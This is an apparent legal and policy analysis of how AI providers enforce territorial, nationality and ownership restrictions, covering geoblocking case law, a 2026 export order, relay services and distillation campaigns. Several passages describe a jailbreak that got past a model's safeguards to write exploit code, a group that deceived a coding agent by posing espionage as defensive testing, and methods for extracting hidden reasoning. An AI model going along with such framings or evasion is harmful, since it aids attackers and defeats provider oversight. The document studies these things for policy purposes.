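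The two approaches can lead to opposite results for the same site. Suppose a small publisher in Canada puts online a book that is out of copyright there but still protected in Britain. The site has no British advertising, no prices in pounds and no block. Under the British approach, the publisher has a good chance of escaping liability. If the book were protected in the Netherlands and the Court of Justice applied its reasoning to a site outside the EU, the publisher would have to block Dutch visitors once it knew, or ought to have known, about the Dutch copyright.

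Smith thinks the Court of Justice either rejected the targeting test or reversed it. Wolters Kluwer is more sympathetic and finds the new approach easier for national courts to apply, because they can assess a block more concretely than a publication's intended audience. *TuneIn* remains the precedent in the UK, where courts may consider new EU judgments but do not have to follow them.

A clause that forbids a developer to "offer" or "market" its model in a country resembles the British test, and a developer that never sought customers there might comply without blocking anyone. A clause that forbids it to "make the model available" there is closer to the European test, under which a provider that leaves its API open to the whole internet already risks a breach. The second wording therefore better suits a drafter who wants to keep excluded users out.

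### Applying the same factors to an API

The Court could protect the publishers because copyright infringement requires a communication to a public, and it could hold that a Dutch reader with a VPN was not part of theirs. Most access restrictions lack this requirement. An export rule or a contract may simply forbid access by people in a certain place, and a user who evades the block has still gained access. A drafter who wants the Anne Frank result has to write it into the text. For instance, a clause could say that a developer does not provide access to a person who evades an effective control, as long as the developer had no reason to know about that person.

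Without such a clause, downloads that get past a company's controls can still be violations, as they were in the Cadence case. The letter of assurance from Cadence's customer carried as little weight as the green box. The authorities also relied on what the company's departments knew, an issue that could not arise in the same way for the manuscripts site because its readers had no accounts.

The table compares the manuscripts site with a commercial API on the points that mattered in these decisions.

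| Factor | The manuscripts site | A commercial API |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of an address lookup | It stops ordinary visitors from the Netherlands | It may find a rented server instead of the user |
| Stricter alternatives | A login would end open access | Customers already have accounts, and usually a payment method on file |
| Cost and practicality | The publishers earn nothing from readers | The provider earns money from customers and can spend some of it on checks |
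| Burden on lawful users | They may lose free access to a public-domain work | They may lose a paid service or have to prove where they are |
| Ways round the block | Known to everyone, but not decisive alone | Equally well known, and sometimes visible in the provider's records |
| User's own declaration | Not an effective measure | Probably no better, and Cadence's letter points the same way |
| What the operator knows | That copyright survives in the Netherlands | Which countries are excluded, and sometimes which accounts are evading |
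| Harm from one evader | One unauthorised reader | Anything from nothing to a disaster |

Most of these differences count against the API provider. The judges refused to require a login because it would have taken away the public's existing free and open access to a work that was in the public domain in their country. An API has never offered such access. Its customers have signed up, accepted terms and usually entered a card number. A further check still has drawbacks, particularly for permitted customers whom it wrongly refuses, but the Court's reason for rejecting logins does not excuse a provider from checking accounts it already holds.

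The argument about excessive territorial scope is also weaker for closed models. The Fund had no right to stop anyone in Belgium from reading the manuscripts, so a rule that took them offline there would have given it a power it did not legally have. A closed model belongs to its developer, who is normally free not to sell it in Belgium. The argument would be somewhat stronger if a restriction aimed at one country led a provider to refuse customers in several neighbouring countries that the restriction did not cover.

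An IP address lookup works less well for an API than for a website, and it often does not locate the API's user. A court should therefore judge the provider's controls as a whole, including how the provider uses its account records, rather than copy the Anne Frank result and accept a state-of-the-art lookup alone.

No court seems to have applied the Anne Frank ruling to AI yet. CMS mentions a pending EU case, *Like Company*, about whether training a language model involves copying protected works and when an AI company is responsible for what its model produces. CMS thinks the ruling may be only marginally relevant to that case, for example in deciding which country's public an AI tool's output reaches. That question concerns copyright in a model's output rather than whether the user should have had access to the model.

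### When one evader is enough

The Court did not list the size of the harm as a separate factor, but it counts when assessing proportionality and balancing the copyright holder's interests against the public's. It hardly needed discussion in the Anne Frank case, because the harm from evasion is small and grows roughly in proportion to the number of evaders. If a better block reduces the number of Dutch readers from 1,000 to 100, it prevents about nine-tenths of the Fund's loss.

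The Anne Frank balance fits AI restrictions well when evading them causes little harm. If a developer leaves a country out because it has no sales team there or does not want to deal with the local regulator, a student who gets in with a VPN does almost no damage. In such cases, a competent block that some people evade should satisfy a duty of reasonable efforts.

The copyright measure, which judges a block by the share of users it stops, fits badly when a restriction is meant to keep a dangerous capability away from a few people. Suppose that 2,000 people in an excluded country try to reach a model, and three of them want help with an attack on a power grid. A stricter block reduces the number who succeed from 1,000 to 100. The evasion rate falls from 50% to 5%, which is excellent on the copyright measure. But the three are likely to be among the most persistent, and all of them may be in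 the remaining 100. If they are, the stricter block has barely changed the risk that the restriction was meant to address.

The Court's test allows for much stricter checks when the harm is graver, because a graver harm can justify a heavier burden on lawful users. Turning away thousands of permitted customers to protect a diary would be absurd, but doing so to protect a power grid might be sensible. This argument for stricter checks is probably right, but it assumes that they would stop the three.

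The test also requires a judge to ask whether another measure would give comparable protection with less interference. For a dangerous capability, there often is one, at least in principle, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests from all users, regardless of location. A Belgian customer could still get help with a spreadsheet, and an attacker could not avoid the refusal by appearing to be in Belgium. Such refusals can also fail, and security researchers sometimes have good reasons to make the requests that are refused. Still, a provider that relied on a country block alone to contain a dangerous capability would have to explain why it chose a control that allows access from most of the world and that users in the blocked countries can evade.

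Refusing particular requests cannot enforce every serious restriction. A company that wants to distill a model can learn a great deal from ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, none of which need look dangerous. A government may also want to deny a foreign military or a sanctioned firm any use of the model, including for harmless office work. In both cases, the restriction depends on who the customer is.

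It also matters who helps users evade the block. The Court excused VPN providers because they carry traffic and do not themselves give anyone the work. A relay service, however, uses accounts it controls to send other people's requests to a model and return the answers, usually for payment, so it is hard to describe as a neutral tool. The BLADE Act draws a similar line by exempting free-expression tools. A relay's liability would still not excuse the model provider, just as a VPN does not excuse a publisher whose block is out of date.

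## Checking users' identity, nationality and ownership

Many restrictions exclude a person or company wherever they are, so even a perfect location check can give the wrong answer. If Russian nationals are excluded, a location check would admit a Russian intelligence officer on holiday in Spain and block a Spanish nurse on holiday in Russia. To enforce these restrictions, the provider has to know who the user is, or who owns the company that holds the account. In June 2026 the US government required one provider, without notice, to find out its users' nationality.

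### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm that Friday to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which took the form of an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence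 before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

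Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no provider's safeguards can withstand every narrow jailbreak, and that applying this standard across the industry would therefore halt nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

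The comparison with other models responds well to the Amazon report, although Anthropic ran the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result. It responds less well to the worry that someone will find a much broader jailbreak. Anthropic thinks this will probably happen eventually and relies on monitoring to detect it quickly.

Commerce based the order on two powers. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer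 with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

### Why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including American ones.

A duty of reasonable efforts might have led to a different result. Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses that evening, required everyone else to declare their status, and started checking documents over the following weeks. Many foreign nationals living in the United States would have kept their access for a while. The legal question would then have been whether a reasonable provider could have worked faster.

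A licence requirement includes no such allowance. Every answer to an unlicensed foreign user was a potential violation, as the downloads that got past Cadence's controls had been. A provider in that position can be certain of complying only by serving nobody. The order therefore kept out every foreign national, but it also kept out every permitted user.

### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick signed a second that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

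The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its users had been without it for about 19 days, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the figure as two weeks. Bove also calls the truce between Anthropic and the administration fragile.

Fable 5 came back without a nationality check. Instead, Anthropic added a safeguard that applies to all users. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

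Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It says these commitments partly continue existing work, and does not say that Commerce made any of them a condition of lifting the order.

Nationality was a poor proxy for the danger. For example, the order's terms cut off a Canadian dentist in Ohio but not an American ransomware gang. The government was concerned about something the model could do, and the dispute ended after Anthropic restricted that behaviour for all users.

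### What selective compliance would require

Suppose a similar order arrived with three months' notice, and the provider wanted to keep serving everyone it lawfully could. It would first have to work out what to check. US export regulations use "foreign person", which is narrower than "foreign citizen" because lawful permanent residents and refugees count as US persons. A French engineer with a green card could therefore keep her access, but a provider that checked only her passport would wrongly refuse her.

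Proving US status can be hard for Americans too. Around half of them have no valid passport, and a driving licence usually isn't proof because states also issue licences to foreign residents. The provider would have to accept birth certificates, naturalisation papers and green cards, and check that each document belonged to the person presenting it.

Business accounts are harder to check because an API key identifies the customer but not the employee using it. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export. In *Thought for the week*, written before he had seen the order, the lawyer Hengesbaugh expected it to rest partly on this rule. He suggested that US companies find out which of their staff could keep using a restricted model if the developer reopened it to US nationals only.

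Users are hardest to check when customers build the model into their own products. For example, a US firm might sell bookkeeping software with a built-in assistant. When a bookkeeper types a question, the software sends it to the model under the firm's API key, so the provider doesn't know the bookkeeper exists, let alone her nationality. To serve only US persons, the provider would have to require the firm to verify each user, mark requests from verified users, and keep records that the provider could audit. If the bookkeeper's employer has connected the assistant to another system, the same checks would be needed there.

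Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that compliance may have to cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes prompts or code to a restricted model. The law firm also advises customers to check model aliases and fallback settings, which could unintentionally send requests to a suspended model. One employee may give an agent a task and another may read the result, so a cautious company would check everyone who can instruct the agent or see its output.

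| Customer | What the provider usually has | What it would also need | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a subscription | Email address, payment card, IP address | Proof of US status, matched to the person | Someone else may use the account |
| A company using the API internally | Contract, billing details, API keys | A list of eligible staff, with separate access for them | Staff may share access or pass on answers |
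| A company selling a product built on the model | The same, but nothing on the product's users | Verification of every user and a marker on each request | The provider has to trust the marker or audit it |
| A customer of a cloud company that hosts the model | Often very little | The cloud company's own checks on all these customers | The provider is one more step away from the user |

For most business use, the provider would have to rely on its customers to check their own users. A duty of reasonable efforts could allow this if the provider required the checks in its contracts, audited some customers and acted on warning signs. A customer's assurance alone should not be enough, because Cadence had such an assurance.

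Commerce's second letter exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, which removed the need to sort staff by nationality. The government still had to decide which organisations to trust, but there were far fewer organisations than users.

### Who owns the customer

A company in an excluded country can get round a location rule without disguising anything, by setting up a subsidiary in a permitted country. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted regions were using its services in this way. Since 4 September 2025 it has therefore excluded organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

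Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of their employees' preferences. It also feared that subsidiaries would use its models for military applications, or distill them to help their parent companies compete with American and allied technology companies. The rule therefore protects commercial interests as well as security.

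The word "indirectly" can be read in more than one way. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the Singapore firm, which is below the threshold. If control is traced through the chain instead, the restriction covers the Singapore firm, because each company owns a majority of the next. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but its emphasis on control favours the second. On that reading, the restriction might also apply where a Chinese parent owns 30% of the shares but holds most of the votes.

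BIS wrote a more exact ownership test into its Affiliates Rule, which it adopted in September 2025 and then suspended. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule would extend the restrictions of the Entity List and some other lists to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%. The rule would add stakes together, so it would cover a company in which one listed party owns 30% and another owns 20%. It would not cover a company that listed parties control but own less than half of.

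The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links it to the US-China trade truce, under which Beijing suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Because governments can suspend the ownership rule as part of a trade deal, a contract drafter would do better to write out the ownership test in full than to refer to the regulation.

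A case from July 2026 shows why it matters whether a restriction covers ownership. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a Financial Times investigation into sales to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied the subsidiaries with advanced AI services. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

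Better VPN detection would have made no difference, because a company in Singapore has no need to disguise a connection from Singapore. A developer whose only duty was to keep its model out of China could do so fully and still supply these subsidiaries. Anthropic's rule would exclude them, assuming their parents own more than half of them. The Affiliates Rule might not apply to them even if it were in force, because the 1260H list is not among the lists it covers.

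Checking ownership is slow because the provider has to ask the customer who owns it, compare the answer with company registers, and repeat both steps when shares are transferred. Registers vary in quality and openness. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to information on companies' beneficial owners, because the rule interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

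No provider could investigate a million small accounts in this way, and most of those accounts belong to individuals with no corporate owner. It makes more sense to start with the largest customers, because they bring in far more revenue than an investigation costs and could do the most with the model. A large customer could respond by splitting its use among many small accounts, so the provider would also need to look for accounts that appear to belong to the same customer.

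### The remote-access rule for chips

BIS has applied a similar test to computing power in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale explains that "remote access" here generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. Chinese companies could not freely import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in places such as Malaysia.

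A chip supplier needs a licence once it knows that a data centre will give excluded companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Capacity at several data centres counts together if they share work as a single unit.

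A company is excluded if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The licence test sets no ownership percentage. A Chinese group's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore is clearly excluded, while a joint venture with a Chinese and a Malaysian parent may be harder to classify.

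According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of whether the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed places. If a customer won't answer questions about ownership, the rule treats this as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead with the sale.

API providers could similarly require ownership details from any business customer that spends more than a certain amount each month, and refuse further service until the customer provides them. Like the 750-chip threshold, a spending threshold would spare small customers a check that is out of proportion to the risk.

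| | Anthropic's ownership rule | Affiliates Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of Anthropic's services | Exports under US export rules | Advanced chips for data centres |
| Owners it targets | Companies from unsupported regions | Parties on certain US lists | Companies based in Macau or 22 countries |
| Test | Control, including ownership above 50% | Combined ownership of 50% or more | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent |
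| Status in early December 2026 | Company policy since September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

This rule concerns computing power, not model APIs. BIS's stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". The licence requirement applies to chips, the equipment that contains them, and related software and technology. Nothing in the law firms' summaries suggests that selling a model's answers to a Chinese-owned customer in itself requires a licence. The same rule also removed the control on model weights.

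The rule can still affect a model provider through the data centre it uses, for example if the provider rents servers in Malaysia to run a model for a very large user in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but the exception does not cover any system that generates text, images or software.

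### Access to particular capabilities

A provider can also sell a model to nearly everyone but reserve certain functions for users it has checked. Under such a verified-user programme, a person can't get a restricted function just by hiding their location, because every user needs approval for it.

Anthropic provided Mythos 5 to its chosen Glasswing partners for defensive work. After 26 June the US government also had a say in who could use it, and it first approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When Anthropic's other model, Fable 5, returned, the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

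Everyone else gets Fable 5, whose classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous and many that are not. Finding a flaw in code is the first step in both repairing and attacking it, so the user's purpose is often unclear from the request. Anthropic blocks these ambiguous requests, along with a margin of probably harmless ones that is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A volunteer who maintains free software may therefore be unable to use Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities, although a bank's security team could use Mythos 5 for the same job.

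OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individual security professionals can verify their identity to get fewer refusals on legitimate cyber work, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 was more restrictive. Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same release, and says the developer told the government which partners were taking part and called the limit a short-term step towards wider availability.

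*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive security tests. A model has no good way to check such a claim during a conversation, but a provider that verifies users in advance can ask for an employer, a contract and a named person. The provider still has to monitor verified accounts, because verification does not show what users do after approval, and a trusted company can employ a thief or lose control of its passwords.

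The security gain also depends on what an unapproved attacker can use instead. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 of the tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten.

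The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. This makes the comparison the right one for judging a verified-user programme, which decides who may use a model with fewer safeguards, though it does not fairly represent Kimi K3's competitors as ordinary users meet them. On these figures, an attacker who got past verification in July would have had a large advantage over one using the open alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the gap real but narrowing, and the programme will protect less as the gap closes.

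### Privacy, discrimination and exclusion

Every identity check creates records that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on one of its contractors might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had supplied them to prove their age. A nationality check for a popular AI model would involve far more people. The provider can reduce this risk by having a specialist firm check the documents and report only whether the user passed, but it would then have less evidence of its own to show a regulator.

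Monitoring affects privacy too. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts its relations with them. A hospital or law firm may object more to having its prompts kept than to a passport check.

Discrimination is the strongest objection to nationality checks. An order like the one of 12 June treats a Russian officer the same as a Canadian or a Korean, although the military-intelligence power behind it concerns only certain countries. It also gives companies a reason to hire fewer foreign engineers, since those engineers cannot use the best coding model. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, except where a law or government order requires it. An order that restricts access to a model would not obviously permit a company to change whom it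 hires.

Ownership checks are easier to defend than nationality checks because they depend on who owns the company rather than on its employees' nationality. They can still be unfair to individuals. A Swedish engineer at a Chinese-owned carmaker in Gothenburg loses access to Claude at work under Anthropic's rule, even if her work has nothing to do with China.

Excluding foreign users can also weaken security. Woodward and Rogoyski argue, in a draft that has not been peer reviewed, that access to the most capable models is becoming part of national cyber defence. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The 19-day outage probably did modest damage, since Woodward and Rogoyski also say that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A year-long restriction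 would be more serious, particularly if attackers could use an open-weight model of similar strength while hospitals and power companies abroad waited for approval.

For a dangerous cyber function, a verified-user programme is on balance better than a nationality check. Far fewer people have to hand over documents, and anyone the provider wrongly refuses can still use the rest of the model, which makes a strict check tolerable in cases where losing the whole service would not be. But the approval criteria can exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. An established company is easier to vet than a freelance researcher in Nairobi with no employer to vouch for him, though he may be just as good at finding vulnerabilities. A provider can reduce this unfairness by publishing its criteria, accepting references from other researchers, and letting refused applicants request a human review.

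## Resellers, relay servers and the duty to respond to known evasion

Checks on location, identity and ownership examine the account holder. A relay service sends other people's requests through accounts it controls, so a provider can check the account holder thoroughly and still learn nothing about the user. American providers have published details of this trade since early 2026, so they can no longer claim to be unaware of it. Providers that know about the trade must do more to meet a reasonable-efforts standard than those that don't.

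### Why a relay passes the location check

Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which the company does not offer in China. She pays a relay service with a server in Japan. Her program sends its requests to that server, which forwards them to Anthropic under one of the relay's accounts and returns the answers. Anthropic sees an account with a working payment method and an IP address that an address database correctly places in Japan, where the relay's server is.

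A user with an ordinary VPN still needs her own account, and its history might give her away. A relay removes most of that evidence too, because one account may serve dozens of strangers and the relay may spread one customer's requests over many accounts.

The provider can still look for unusual behaviour, such as an account that asks about tax law, protein chemistry and video games within the same minute, day and night. But a legitimate software company whose product uses the model also sends many strangers' requests under one key. In their audit of unofficial services, Zhang and colleagues distinguished these services from legitimate ones mainly by disclosure. They counted a service only if it sold access on its own credentials, bypassed regional limits and did not document where it sent requests. A provider cannot apply that test from its traffic logs alone, so it may have to ask customers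 who their users are.

The market extends well beyond a few AI companies. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes students, professors, tech workers and hobbyists who buy access to Claude, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. Fraud helps explain the discount, since Anthropic reports that relays use stolen cards and stolen API keys. A relay can also save and sell its customers' conversations. Prices that low would presumably also attract people in permitted countries, so not every relay customer is avoiding a geographic block.

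Some users may reach a model they are barred from using without trying to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi models. It makes a similar allegation against DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. If this is right, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company used Claude while believing he was using a Chinese model. An evasion rate would not count him, because he never tried to evade the restriction.

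### The count of relay servers

The best outside measurement of relay servers comes from the security company Team Cymru. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their count later grew to more than 80,000, which is why two very different totals are in circulation (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*).

Of the 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran one freely available program and 1,353 ran its predecessor. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider could not solve the problem by blocking one or two hosts. Markovic gives no similar breakdown for the 80,000, which is a running total and may include relays that have since closed.

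Neither total is a count of users. In one cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. An address can represent one student or a whole office. Over eight days in late August, these addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show how many people tried to get access and failed.

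The researchers also saw 17 relays sending traffic directly to Anthropic's API and uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic notes the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but ordinary programming could also produce this ratio, because a coding assistant often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets a few lines back. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers, so it could not tell whether anyone was using them for distillation.

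### What Anthropic has counted

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

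Anthropic also found a single relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Qian argues that such networks are part of a general market, and that Anthropic and the White House have misread them as tools that a few Chinese laboratories designed to extract American models. If Qian is right, shutting out one laboratory leaves the network in business, because thousands of other customers will still pay for new accounts.

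Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in its September report and gave totals for five of them. All the figures in this table come from Anthropic.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
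| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own relay through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

No outsider appears to have checked these figures, and doing so would require Anthropic's account records. For the February cases, Anthropic matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and sometimes had confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also campaigns for export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

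US agencies support the general allegation. MeriTalk reports that in a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's report also names five of the six companies. The advisory is not clearly independent confirmation, because the agencies have their own intelligence but may also have relied on what the American companies told them.

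The accused companies have said less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. That denial addresses only why K3 improved, so it could be true even if Moonshot sent Claude millions of requests.

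The Alibaba figures also raise a question about Anthropic's own efforts. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the company accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to obtain 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges fell in May and early June, the September total would leave at least 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or roughly 2.2 million a day. A court judging Anthropic's efforts would want to know whether traffic more than tripled after Anthropic had identified the campaign, or whether Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed in June, in which case the increase is smaller or did not happen.

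### Whether relay customers get the advertised model

Customers who pay a relay for a particular model may not get it. In a March 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model, at three popular unofficial services. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the check, and another three (12.5%) differed substantially from the official model.

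Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API, but what was supposedly the same model scored about 37% through the three services.

A failed check does not prove that the service swapped the model, because fingerprinting gives probabilities. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the answers match a specific other model. They also warn against applying the results to the other 14 services they identified. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so their results don't provide a substitution rate for Claude.

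Still, counting relay customers probably overestimates evasion. That should not reassure providers much, since 10 of the 24 endpoints matched the official model well enough to pass.

The audit also suggests that suing relay operators will rarely work, because individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper. A provider will usually have to act through its own systems instead.

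### What the provider has to do once it knows

A provider that knows in general that some excluded users get through should be obliged to look for them, but that knowledge alone should not put it in breach. Once the search or an outside tip points to a particular account, the provider has to deal with it.

Relays fall between these two cases, since a provider may be sure that an account belongs to a relay without knowing where any of its users are. Knowing that the account is a relay should be enough to close it. Zhang and colleagues note that official terms of service prohibit reselling API keys, so the provider can act on the resale without proving that anyone is in China.

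Team Cymru has given the affected AI providers the relay addresses it found. A provider that received the list and never compared it with its own logs would come close to the "wilful avoidance of facts" that US export rules treat as evidence of knowledge. A match is a reason to investigate before banning anyone, because rented servers change hands and the new tenant may be innocent.

Anthropic tightened its monitoring after the Financial Times investigated how Chinese companies were using Claude. The company now checks signals such as the time zone set on a user's computer and targets relay services directly, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (July 2026). A time zone is weak evidence by itself, because people travel and Singapore shares one with Beijing. It is more useful alongside a relay address or a payment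 method that many accounts share.

**Closing accounts.** Banning one account may achieve very little. Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied Claude to virologists in unsupported countries, some of whom had links to military institutions. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

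Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together, but it may have to leave suspected accounts open while it traces the rest. A few days' delay seems easy to defend if the provider records why it waited, but several weeks would be much harder to defend, especially if the users were doing dangerous work.

Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers a document check. But Qian reports that each new control, including live biometric checks, has led to services for evading it, some of which exploit ordinary and often disadvantaged people. Passing a check should therefore not exempt an account from later suspicion, and regulators that demand stricter checks should consider the harm to people whose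 faces and documents evaders will use.

A provider can also make evasion less useful by limiting what an evader gains. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows another model how to work through a problem. Claude now gives users a summary of this reasoning. When Fable 5.1 appeared in September, Anthropic also began preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. According to Lin, OpenAI has disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

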